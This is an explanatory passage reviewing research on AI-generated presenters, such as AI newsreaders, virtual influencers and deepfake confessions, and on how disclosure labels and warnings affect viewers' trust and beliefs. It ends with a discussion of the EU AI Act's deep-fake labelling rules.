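AI newsreaders have been on air since at least 2018, when China's state news agency Xinhua introduced its first. *AI anchors as transmitters of public diplomacy* (2025) notes that Xinhua models them on its own journalists and doesn't always label them clearly. Viewers may therefore recognise a real journalist even though that person never read the bulletin.

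The experiments on whether people trust such newsreaders are less well controlled than the dental experiment. In *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors*, Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro showed 152 people an AI newsreader and 154 people a human one presenting the same video. Both groups reported similar levels of trust, but only the AI group received a description of technology for personalising the news. The promise of personalised news could have raised trust, offsetting any loss caused by the artificial presenter.

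In *Man vs. Machine*, an older University of Florida experiment from the Covid-19 period, people found a human newsreader more credible than an AI one, though they rated both highly. But the two had the same influence on what people intended to do and what further information they planned to seek.

### Virtual influencers

Virtual influencers are computer-generated characters that promote products on their own social media accounts. Most look human, and a designer or company chooses their appearance and words. Rozy, created by the South Korean company Sidus Studio X, has advertised health supplements.

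Du and You (2026), in *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising*, tested whether a virtual influencer sells supplements as well as a human does. They showed 120 students in South Korea two Instagram-style advertisements for an invented brand of vitamin C. Half of the students saw a human influencer and half saw a virtual one. Each advertisement stayed on screen for eight seconds while a camera tracked the students' eyes.

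Nobody had told the students whether the influencer they saw was human or virtual, but most could tell when asked. Of those who saw a virtual influencer, 82% identified it as virtual, and 72% of those who saw a human identified the person as human. Counting every mistaken or uncertain answer about the humans as a false alarm gives a d-prime of about 1.5, roughly twice that of the people who judged short AI-generated clips in the DF26 experiment. Computer-generated characters may look more stylised than clips made to pass as webcam recordings, which could explain the difference. The students were unfamiliar with these accounts, so the result doesn't show how many regular followers know that a character is invented.

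Students who saw a virtual influencer liked the advertisement less than those who saw a human one, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, and their intention to buy the vitamins was 0.70 points lower. They also looked at the influencer's face about a third longer and at the product about 30% less. Among students who saw a human, those who looked longer at the face had a stronger intention to buy, but there was no such link for virtual influencers. Du and You suggest that viewers were checking who or what was speaking, but the virtual faces could have held attention simply because they were unfamiliar.

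The experiment used only two human and two virtual influencers, matched through a pretest on ten students, so some of the difference may come from those four faces. It also doesn't show whether realising that the influencer was virtual made students less willing to buy. Du and You found no link between correct recognition and buying intentions, but their analysis combined both groups. A correct answer meant "human" in one group and "virtual" in the other, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Only 11 students failed to recognise a virtual influencer, too few for a useful comparison with those who did.

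Researchers studying AI sales presenters often tell viewers whether the presenter is a real person or AI. In one experiment in *Human Presence in Short-Form Video Advertising* (2026), all 769 participants saw the same AI-made still of someone reviewing a product. Some read that the person on screen was the video's creator, and others read that it was an AI avatar standing in for the creator. This design isolates the effect of what viewers believe about the presenter, but it can't show how an unlabelled AI host would perform in a moving video.

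People can also become attached to a virtual influencer. Researchers call this a parasocial relationship, a one-sided sense of knowing someone from the media. *When parasocial relationships meet food technology neophobia* (2026) examined virtual influencers who recommended upcycled foods, which are made from ingredients that would otherwise go to waste. People who felt closer to the influencer were more inclined to buy the foods. Closeness was also associated with how likeable and authentic the character seemed, and with how much it revealed about its fictional private life. These are correlations, and the study had no human influencer for comparison, so the results don't show that a virtual influencer builds attachment as well as a human does.

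*Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers* (Lin, Fikry and colleagues, 2026), a review of 1,676 articles, found no general rule that human influencers persuade better than virtual ones. Some of the research it covers suggests that people follow a virtual influencer's recommendation when it seems useful, and a human's when they identify with the person. The type of product also matters, which may explain why the human did better with vitamins, whose benefits buyers can hardly check.

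### An eerie face or an empty claim?

The usual explanation for dislike of virtual people is the uncanny valley. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to a figure as it becomes more humanlike, find it eerie when it is almost human, and like it again once the resemblance is complete. The alternative explanation is that viewers object because a virtual influencer, for example, has never tasted the food it praises and has no reputation of its own to lose if the praise is false.

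If eeriness is the problem, a nearly human figure should do worse than an obvious cartoon on any topic, and better animation should help. If the problem is instead that the figure has no experiences of its own, viewers' beliefs about it should matter more than its appearance, and the negative effect should be larger for personal claims than for plain facts.

The dental experiment counts against the simplest version of the uncanny valley hypothesis, because the lifelike avatar did better than the cartoon. Viewers rated the lifelike avatar's appearance below the real woman's, but they were just as willing to follow its advice as hers. The result isn't decisive, because the avatar may have been realistic enough to no longer seem uncanny, and a cartoon may seem too frivolous for advice about surgery. Lin and colleagues also cite research in which very humanlike virtual influencers struck people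 as uncanny.

*AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* (Alber, Askay and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of believing that a speaker is AI, separately from the speaker's appearance. In the experiment, 500 people listened to an AI voice telling a first-person story of addiction to flavoured vapes, with only the words on screen. Afterwards, the researchers told some participants that the narrator was AI and others that it was human. Those told it was AI rated the speaker 3.25 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for those told it was human. Participants who received no information gave 3.60, perhaps because most assumed that the narrator was real.

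The voice was the same in every group, so an eerie sound can't explain the difference. Ratings of the message's credibility did not differ significantly, which suggests that participants thought less of the narrator without rejecting the case against flavoured tobacco. A natural explanation for the lower rating is that an AI has never been addicted and so has no such story of its own to tell. A general dislike of AI could also explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two because it had no version in which the voice gave only impersonal facts. The speaker scale also included qualities such as "cares about me", which many people would say no software has.

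Research on the senses, summarised by Lin and colleagues, comes closer to separating these explanations. People accept that a virtual influencer can comment on how something looks or sounds, but doubt what it says about touch, smell or taste. This doubt can lower their intention to buy. The disadvantage shrinks when the advertisement focuses on sights and sounds, or gives technical information that makes the character seem more capable. Eeriness alone would not predict this, because a face shouldn't become less eerie when the advertisement describes different sensations.

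In interviews for *Exploring the Acceptance of AI Video Technology in Distance Learning Environments*, students who took one online module with their instructor and another with the instructor's AI clone said they engaged more with the human, which they attributed to authentic interaction and personal connection. But people can be wrong about why they react as they do, and a slightly odd face might make a lesson feel less personal without the student realizing it.

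Virtual endorsers' lack of experience explains more of the resistance to them than their eeriness does, but visible flaws are still a good explanation for why the synthetic virus lesson was less credible. Accountability is the least tested explanation, because none of these experiments varied who would answer for a false claim. In the dental experiment, viewers who learned that the lifelike presenter was AI were less willing to return to the dentist, but not significantly less willing to follow the instructions. They may have been judging the dentist for using an avatar.

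### Endorsing a product without having used it

Suppose an AI-generated woman in an advertisement says a cream cleared her skin in two weeks. Her testimonial is false even if the cream works, because she does not exist. A viewer who thinks she is a real customer is misled about the evidence for the cream as well as about her. If she said only that the cream contained no perfume, the truth of the claim would not depend on who said it.

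Unlike a virtual influencer, a human one could have used the skin cream she endorses, and her followers have some means of checking. Human endorsers also read scripts, and some have never used the product, but viewers know this and make allowances. Du and You refer to warranting theory, which holds that information about a person is more convincing when that person can't easily manipulate it. A human influencer's skin may also appear in friends' photographs, whereas a virtual influencer's skin always looks the way its designer wants. Beauty filters weaken this advantage, because a filtered influencer may really use the cream while showing skin that she doesn't have.

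More realistic animation would reduce any uncanny-valley eeriness, but it would make the false testimonial more misleading, because fewer viewers would realise that nobody had tried the cream. An advertiser could avoid the false testimonial by having the invented presenter report a genuine trial on real customers.

A creator may consent to an avatar of herself advertising a skin cream. If she has used the cream for a month, the avatar can truthfully say so on her behalf, and she risks losing her followers' trust if its claims are false. But software generates the clear skin on the screen, so her avatar's appearance is no evidence that the cream works.

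## Experiments on telling viewers that a person is AI-generated

A label disclosing that a presenter is AI-generated may be meant to correct viewers' belief that the presenter is a real person, reduce the influence of what the presenter says, or let viewers who would rather not watch AI-generated people skip the video. A label can achieve one of these aims and fail at another, so an experiment that measures only trust can't show whether labels work in general.

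| Aim | What to measure | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a false belief | Whether viewers think the person exists and said the words | Belief falls for synthetic people but not for real ones |
| Reduce influence | What viewers believe or do afterwards | Influence disappears where the claim depended on a real person |
| Allow choice | What viewers watch, skip or filter out | Viewing matches each person's own preferences |

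Reducing an AI-generated person's influence on viewers isn't always desirable. A label should stop viewers from treating an AI-generated woman's clear skin as evidence that a cream works, but it would do harm if it made them ignore sound advice on descaling a kettle.

### Warnings about a faked confession

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested the first two aims in three preregistered experiments. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video of John Carter, an invented local official, who sits in a bar and admits taking a bribe, apparently unaware of the camera. The researchers made the deepfake by swapping one actor's face onto another's. In a control version, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words, so the researchers could measure how guilty Carter seemed to people who hadn't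 heard him confess.

A specific warning before the video stated that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A generic warning only asked people to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both came with a short explanation of what a deepfake is. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Zero meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

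The first experiment had 175 participants. Those who watched the deepfake after a specific warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 among those who watched the control video. They also considered him less suitable for public office. The second experiment, with 275 participants, added unwarned groups and a real version of the confession:

| Average rating, from −3 to +3 | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
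|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, after the deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Guilt, after the real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| "It is a deepfake", after the deepfake | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
| "It is a deepfake", after the real video | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.97 |

The control group's guilt rating was −0.29, so the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points when viewers got no warning and by 0.91 points when they got the specific warning. The specific warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. This percentage is rough because only 34 people were in the specifically warned group.

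The third experiment had 223 participants and used a different kind of video, in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, tells her followers that somebody saw her eating a burger. The researchers generated the deepfake with software trained on a single three-minute recording of the actor. Of those who saw it without a warning, 87.5% believed that Palmer had eaten the burger and gave the video as a reason, compared with 56% of those who received a specific warning.

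Some people may simply not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake:

| Experiment | Warned viewers who thought the deepfake was fake | Share of them who still relied on it to judge the person guilty | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 75 | 54% | 12% of those who saw the control video |
| 2 | 47 of 74 | 45% | 10% of those who saw the control video |
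| 3 | 30 of 50 | 50% | 83% of those who saw the real video unwarned |

About half of the people who accepted that the confession was fake still used it as evidence. This is the paper's most striking result, but it has other possible explanations. Clark and Lewandowsky combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" when they coded the answers, so the people counted as accepting that the video was fake seem to include some who thought it was only maybe a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession has a 40% chance of being real has a reason to think that Carter is "maybe" guilty.

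The story may also have confused participants. Carter is a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, and participants learned nothing about him except his confession. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, whose crimes are real within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it.

The ratings from the first experiment give this explanation some support. The 52 people who thought the video was fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole warned group, so the 23 who did not think so must also have averaged about 0.87. If people were using the video as evidence, those who thought it was fake should have found Carter less guilty. They did in the third experiment, where, by the same calculation, people who accepted the warning averaged 0.67 and the others about 1.6.

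### From a confession to an ordinary presenter

A faked confession is unusual because a confession's value as evidence depends entirely on who is speaking. If Carter never said the words, there is no reason left to think that he took a bribe, so viewers who still rely on the video are making a mistake. It is not a mistake to follow a labelled avatar's instructions for descaling a kettle.

The confession experiments are therefore most relevant to synthetic people who give testimony, such as an invented customer who says a cream cleared her skin. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They used Synthesia, the avatar software from the food-hygiene lesson, to make a woman who appears in a podcast and says she saw a politician drive away from a hit-and-run. She accuses someone else, so viewers have to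 decide whether to trust her as a witness.

Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, far more than Clark and Lewandowsky's. Their warning was also more explicit, since it added that "the content is likely to be false". The warning considerably reduced how guilty people thought the politician was, but warned viewers still thought he was guiltier than people who had only read about the accident did.

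In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning reduced perceived guilt more when she was introduced as a doctor, probably because viewers had relied on her more to begin with. Even with both the warning and the fraud convictions, the video still had about half the influence it had with the doctor's introduction and no warning.

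Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept using the accusation because they had no other explanation for the crash. Rejecting it would leave them with a victim but no culprit, which people find unsatisfying. Viewers who reject a skin-cream advertisement have no such event left to explain, so a label might remove more of its influence. But the warning in these experiments filled the screen for at least five seconds, and a small label in a feed is much easier to miss.

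Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment by Hameleers and colleagues on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw either a real speech or a deepfake. In the deepfakes, Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters, and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacked immigrants. People found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks shown after the video lowered belief further but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

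The fact-checks helped with the first aim but not the second. However, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, and the deepfakes did not change people's views on the riot or immigration. Clark and Lewandowsky, and Spearing and colleagues, asked their questions straight after the video, so their experiments don't show how long the remaining influence lasts.

Amelia Palmer is the closest of these figures to an everyday online presenter. According to the script in *Seeing is Believing*, a supplement to Clark and Lewandowsky's research, she talks straight to the camera in a picture-perfect kitchen, although she is making a confession. In the dental experiment in the previous section, viewers who were told that a lifelike presenter was AI-generated were not significantly less willing to follow her instructions. That result fits the confession experiments if people mostly judge a message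 by its content, which serves them well when the advice is sound but leaves them open to invented testimony.

### What the brain and eyes register

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements while 30 people looked at 240 faces for four seconds each. Half of the faces were AI-generated and half were photographs. Each appeared with no label, with "Made with AI" or with "Made by a human", so some labels were false. This design separates the effect of a face being AI-generated from the effect of its label.

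Electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny changes in voltage as groups of brain cells respond to a picture. The researchers examined three parts of this response:

- The N2 is a dip in voltage about 0.2 to 0.35 seconds after a picture appears. It tends to be larger when something stands out or is unexpected.
- The P3 is a rise at about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. It tends to be larger when people have to revise their understanding of what they are seeing.
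- The late positive potential is a longer rise, measured here from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, that grows with how much a picture matters to the viewer emotionally.

AI-generated and real faces produced nearly the same brain responses on all three measures: the N2, the P3 and the late positive potential. The N2 tended to be larger when a face had a label, which suggests that people registered the label early. The P3 tended to be larger when the label was false than when there was no label, so people may have noticed a contradiction and looked again. The late positive potential didn't change, so there was no sign that labels altered the emotional response to a face.

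The N2 and P3 results are tentative because the range of plausible values for each estimated increase (0.19 and 0.17 millionths of a volt) included zero. The P3 increase was also measured against unlabelled faces. The researchers would need to compare false labels with true ones to show that people reacted to the contradiction and not just to having a label.

Labels had a clearer effect on eye movements. With a label present, viewers' eyes rested at each point for about 5% less time. Their eyes also stopped about 4% more often on AI-generated faces, but hardly any more often on real ones. The total time spent looking at the picture did not clearly increase, so looking at the label probably left less time for the face.

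Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the faces gave viewers no reliable cue to their origin, so the label was the main source of information. This is hard to reconcile with how they chose the faces, because faces that people can tell are artificial do provide a cue. In a preliminary study, 169 people rated AI-generated faces for how artificial they looked, and the researchers kept the 82 that raters reliably recognised as AI. On average, 84% of raters gave these faces more than 70 out of 100 for looking AI-generated.

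The paper takes the lack of a difference in three brain signals to mean that viewers could see no difference. But people can see that one cup is red and another blue without either producing a larger N2. The participants rated how likely each face was to be AI-generated, and those ratings would be a better test of what they could see than the brain signals and gaze on which the paper bases its conclusion.

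If the P3 effect is real, viewers could at least partly tell the AI faces from the photographs. A false label can only seem wrong to someone who has some idea of what the face really is. Without any cue, viewers would find "Made by a human" equally plausible on both kinds of face. The backgrounds may have helped, since they were white in the photographs and pastel in many of the AI pictures.

The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people notice labels and check them against the picture. It can't show what happens when an AI face looks convincingly real, which is when a label matters most.

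### The disclosure penalty

Labels can also make people trust or like whoever used the AI less, even when the content is the same. This effect is called the disclosure penalty. The best-known evidence for it comes from 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of their results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

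Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, for example by saying that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had checked the result. It fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use. A creator who cares only about trust therefore has to weigh a certain loss against a possible larger one. If disclosure lowered viewers' trust by 18% and exposure lowered it by 30% (an invented figure), hiding the AI would preserve more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 60%.

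In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in real people and organisations that had used AI for their work. None of the tasks they list involves watching an AI-generated person, so their results may apply more to the dentist or teacher who uses an avatar than to the avatar itself. The dental experiment fits this reading, because disclosure made people less willing to return to the dentist.

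Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found a different pattern with advertising and campaign copy, which also had no visible person. MIT Sloan reports that people preferred the AI's copy when they didn't know who had written it. Learning the source raised their opinion of work involving humans but didn't change their opinion of AI work, a pattern the researchers call "human favoritism". It puts AI content at a disadvantage beside human content, but labelling an AI advertisement wouldn't by itself make people like it less.

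The tobacco experiment in the previous section found the opposite. Calling the narrator AI lowered its rating, while calling it human barely raised the rating. The results may differ because the narrator told a personal story, whereas advertising copy doesn't depend on its author's life, but the two experiments also used different questions and materials.

Disclosing that AI made a short video may attract viewers but lower their opinion of it. Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, summarises an experiment by Chen, Wang and Hao on 479 people in China. Participants saw a screenshot of a TikTok video introducing a product, and half of them also saw a headline stating that AI had generated the video. The headline raised participants' intention to engage with the video but lowered their rating of its quality. Among people who thought highly of AI's abilities, it raised the quality rating as well.

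A screenshot has no voice, movement or speech, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an AI presenter. Lau also mentions no person in the picture. Some newer experiments have used longer material or studied continued watching:

- Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From AI labels to trust*, showed 617 people a video of more than five minutes about the Pomodoro method, a way of dividing work into timed sessions. OpenAI's Sora had generated it. A label lowered how authentic people found the video but had no direct effect on trust, perceived risk, or willingness to use or share the advice. Fu and colleagues describe scenes, captions and narration, but no presenter.
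- Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, studied 720 TikTok users aged 18 to 24. Disclosure lowered trust and increased perceived risk, both of which went with less interest in watching on. But it also had a direct positive effect on that interest, which the researchers attribute to curiosity.

To introduce the problem, Xiao and colleagues describe an AI-generated weather reporter who warns of strong winds and is then blown away. A label on such a clip might make someone keep watching to see what happens next. That curiosity could fade once labels are common, and it is weak evidence of whether people would believe a labelled reporter who gave an ordinary forecast.

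Very few experiments on the disclosure penalty show people a talking AI person and vary only whether they know the person is AI-generated. The dental experiment did this, as did Spearing and colleagues, although their warning also said that the content was probably false. Researchers have paid more attention to still images of faces. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues in which people looked at real photographs and were told that some were AI-generated. Smiles that people believed were AI-generated produced a weaker emotional response in the brain, but the response to angry faces was unaffected. A label might likewise make viewers warm less to a smiling presenter, even if it doesn't change what they think of the advice.

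### What a missing label implies

Labels also affect unlabelled videos. When some false news stories carry a warning, people tend to find the unmarked stories more credible, including false ones that nobody has checked. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, it persists even after people receive an explanation of how the labelling works.

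A missing AI label is some evidence that a clip is real. Suppose a feed has 1,000 clips of people talking, of which 900 are real and 100 are synthetic. The platform labels half of the synthetic clips and none of the real ones. That leaves 950 unlabelled clips, 50 of them synthetic. The chance that a clip is synthetic is therefore 10% before a viewer checks for a label, and about 5% (50 in 950) if there is none.

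The same missing label is much less reassuring when synthetic clips are common. If half of the 1,000 clips were synthetic and the platform labelled half of those, 250 of the 750 unlabelled clips would still be synthetic, or one in three. In general, if a share *p* of clips is synthetic and a share *c* of those has a label, the chance that an unlabelled clip is synthetic is:

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

A viewer who treats this chance as zero is mistaken, but in the first feed the mistake does less harm than it might seem. At the DF26 experiment's rates, a viewer without labels would catch about 53 of the 100 synthetic clips and wrongly suspect 216 real people. If he had labels and trusted every unlabelled clip, he would catch the 50 labelled ones and suspect no real people. If he used both the labels and his own judgement, he would catch about 76 but again suspect 216 real people.

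This comparison assumes that the unlabelled synthetic clips are a random half of the synthetic clips, which is unlikely because people who want to deceive viewers have the most reason to avoid a label. Suppose that 20 of the 100 synthetic clips are scams and none of the scams has a label. The chance that a clip is a scam is then 2% overall and 2.1% if it has no label. A missing label therefore makes a clip less likely to be synthetic but slightly more likely to be a scam, so it gives viewers no reason to be less wary of scams.

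Evidence on images suggests that people treat a label about how a picture was made as if it were about whether the accompanying claim is true. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, summarises an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But the labels also made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

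Mixing human and AI content can also increase the disclosure penalty. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles that humans had written, but described some as AI-written. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, this description lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. This may be because a host who uses AI seems to make less effort than hosts who write their own profiles.

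If the same is true of video, an honest creator of avatars would fare worst in a feed where only some AI-generated clips are labelled. Her labelled clip would appear beside clips of real people and unlabelled synthetic clips that viewers take for real. The label would make viewers trust her less, and creators who hid their AI use would benefit by avoiding that loss of trust. However, the Airbnb experiment used written profiles, and nobody has yet shown the same effect with talking avatars.

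Labels can also create doubt rather than reassure viewers. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the generic warning lowered guilt ratings after the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Spearing and colleagues found that warned viewers also trusted the voiceover less, although the warning was about the video that the voiceover introduced. A warning about one clip may make people trust the next clip more, because it has no label, or less, because the warning reminded them that fakes exist. An experiment could test this by showing a labelled avatar, an unlabelled avatar and a real presenter in the same feed, then comparing trust in the last two with trust in the same clips in a feed without labels.

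Mitrevska and colleagues propose labelling human-made content too, so that a missing label would mean only that the content's origin is unknown. This would help only if the labels were reliable, because a scammer who could attach "Made by a human" to a synthetic presenter would gain more from that label than from having none.

### Wording and placement

The choice between a specific and a generic warning depends on the aim. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the specific warning convinced people that the deepfake was fake. The generic warning did not change whether people thought the video was a deepfake, but it reduced the video's influence almost as much as the specific one did. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because such warnings can also spread doubt about real videos.

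Specific warnings can do similar damage when they are wrong. Without a warning, 90% of people judged Carter guilty on the basis of the real video, compared with 66% when the researchers falsely said it was a deepfake. In the influencer experiment, by contrast, a false warning did not significantly change whether people thought the real video was fake or how they judged Palmer.

Many viewers who accepted a correct warning gave other reasons for thinking the video was fake. In the second experiment, 71% of them pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 43% mentioned the warning. Unwarned viewers had found the deepfake no more suspicious than the real video, so the warning probably made people look for flaws, which they then gave as reasons for their judgment.

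Research reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people correctly associated the labels "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. "Deepfake" would therefore be unfair to a creator who made an avatar of herself, because it implies she meant to deceive. "AI-generated" would be accurate, but it would not warn viewers that a faked confession is dangerous.

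Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn it could mislead. According to LeeYouk's summary, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings about harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. A platform could use labels about origin to correct beliefs, but it would need warnings about harm to limit the spread of a dangerous fake.

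The label "AI-generated", like "altered or synthetic", could apply whether or not the presenter exists. None of these experiments tested a more specific label, such as "This person does not exist" or "AI copy of the channel's owner". The closest evidence is on retouching labels, where naming the altered body part lowered trust but did not clearly work better than a general notice.

LeeYouk cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures on news articles made people check sources more often, but also trust the articles less and subscribe less. Most participants still preferred detail. If a label is meant to correct false beliefs, the increase in source-checking is a benefit, but a publisher who judged the label by subscriptions would drop it.

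The experiments placed their labels in quite different ways:

| Experiment | Label or warning | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Spearing and colleagues | Flagged as a deepfake, content probably false | Alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video |
| Fu and colleagues | "AI-Generated Content/Synthetic Video" | Upper left, about 5% of the picture, throughout the video |
| Mitrevska and colleagues | "Made with AI" or "Made by a human" | Lower right corner of a still face, for four seconds |
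| Li and Yang | "Content generated by AI" | Lower left of health news and advertisements |

Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, found that their label had no overall effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share among 800 people. This may be because the label was small and in a corner rather than on its own screen, because it didn't suggest that anything was false, or because the content was written health information. They also recruited the labelled group before the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less secure than a random split.

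A corner label competes with the face for attention. In the experiment by Mitrevska and colleagues, the label was far enough from the centre of the face that people had to move their eyes to read it. Viewers have time to do this with a still image, but in a video the presenter keeps talking, and a five-second clip may end before they look away from her mouth. Fu and colleagues' participants had more than five minutes to notice the label, and only 8 of the original 640 failed a check on which version they had seen. However, they were also taking part in a study and expected questions.

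Putting the warning before the video makes it hard to miss, but a five-second warning before a five-second clip would double the viewing time. That might be acceptable for a politician's faked confession but excessive for an avatar flying above the clouds. None of these experiments compared positions while keeping the wording and the video the same, so they can't show how much less effective a less intrusive label would be.

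### Letting viewers choose

Labels could help viewers choose what to watch even if they had no effect on average viewing time. Suppose that half of viewers dislike synthetic presenters and half enjoy them. After reading a label, the first half watch for ten seconds less and the second half for ten seconds more. The average stays the same, but both groups get closer to what they wanted. Researchers who reported only the average would miss this effect.

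To test this aim, researchers would have to ask people about their preferences and then see whether labels brought their viewing into line with them. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues did so. Disclosure made TikTok users more interested in watching, but this could be because people who like AI videos used the label to find one, or because the label sparked curiosity in people who would rather have scrolled on.

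LeeYouk built a prototype feed in which creators mark which parts of an image AI generated and explain why they used it. Viewers can have those parts blurred and choose whether to reveal them. In a test with 15 viewers, people used the explanations to judge how far to trust a post and reported becoming more aware of partly edited images. The test used pictures of an armed conflict and was too small to show how many people would filter AI content in everyday use.

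An earlier interview for the same project shows why a simple label can lead to poor choices. A creator who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout had not disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. A viewer who wants to avoid invented people may not mind AI that fills in the edge of a photograph, but if both carry the same label, they can't avoid the invented people without also skipping the edited photographs.

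## Disclosure laws

Disclosure laws differ in whether they cover invented people or real ones. New York and California require a label on advertisements with performers who don't exist, while Norway's rule covers real people whose bodies have been retouched. The European Union's rule is broader than any of these, but its text refers to "existing persons", so it is debatable whether it covers invented ones. In most places, the duty to disclose also depends on who made the video, whether it is meant to sell something and how much the software changed.

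### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that supply image and video generators ("providers") to add a machine-readable mark to their systems' output and offer a way to detect it. People and organisations that use those systems professionally ("deployers") must tell viewers when the result is a "deep fake". They can't rely on the hidden mark for this, because viewers would need a tool to read it.

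Under the Act, a deep fake is a picture, recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that someone is liable to mistake for something authentic or true. This is much wider than the ordinary meaning of deepfake, because the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone and the definition does not exempt copies made with the person's consent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include the example of a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results.

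The word "existing" is harder to apply to an invented presenter. The Commission reads it to cover anyone who "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", because realistic invented people can also deceive viewers. Its guidelines expressly count realistic AI-generated avatars and personas as "persons". On this reading, a business's video of an invented woman explaining how to descale a kettle needs a label. On an ordinary reading, she would resemble an "existing" person only if she happened to look like somebody real.

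The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. An advertiser contesting a fine could argue that the Commission's reading makes the word "existing" almost redundant. The word would still exclude dragons, but the other half of the definition already does that, because hardly anyone would take a dragon for authentic. The Commission could reply that the literal reading would let an advertiser avoid the label by altering a real woman's face until she resembled nobody. The Commission's reading serves the Act's purpose better, though the advertiser's is closer to the wording. Even if the advertiser won, the generator's provider would still have to add a hidden mark, because that duty doesn't depend on the definition of a deep fake.

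The guidelines leave out scenes that break the laws of nature and have no potential to mislead, such as people flying without mechanical aids. YouTube's example of its avatar tool shows a creator flying above the clouds, so it might need no label under EU law, although a video of the same avatar in a kitchen would need one.

Whether filtered or retouched output must be marked depends on the size and effect of the change. Providers don't have to mark the output of a tool that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original. The Commission's examples of exempt changes include noise reduction and sharpening for clarity, which closely match YouTube's description of what it did to Shorts in 2025. Providers must mark "face replacement or substantial facial modification" and changes to someone's body shape or skin colour.

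Whether a video needs the visible label depends on whether the change affects how authentic or truthful it seems. The guidelines list "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among the changes that may be too minor to create a deep fake, depending on context, but they name making an actor look younger as a change likely to mislead an audience. A filter that makes a presenter look ten years younger probably needs a label in an advertisement for night cream, because her skin is presented as evidence that the cream works, but it may not need one in a video about kettles. The duty applies only to AI systems, so someone who made the same changes by hand in a photo editor would not need this label.

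The label must appear by the time viewers first see the deep fake, and it must be easy to notice and understand. For a video, this usually means a notice at the start, and another later if people are likely to join partway through. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional may carry a more discreet notice that doesn't spoil them. Advertisements qualify for the discreet notice only in some cases, and anything that also informs the audience needs the full label.

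Several groups have no duty to label:

- people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes
- platforms that only distribute videos made by others
- companies that commission an advertisement but have no say in whether or how the agency uses AI.

The EU's disclosure rules also apply to a professional creator who lives outside the EU but expects people there to see her video. The European Commission counts posting a deep fake on the open internet as directing it at the EU.

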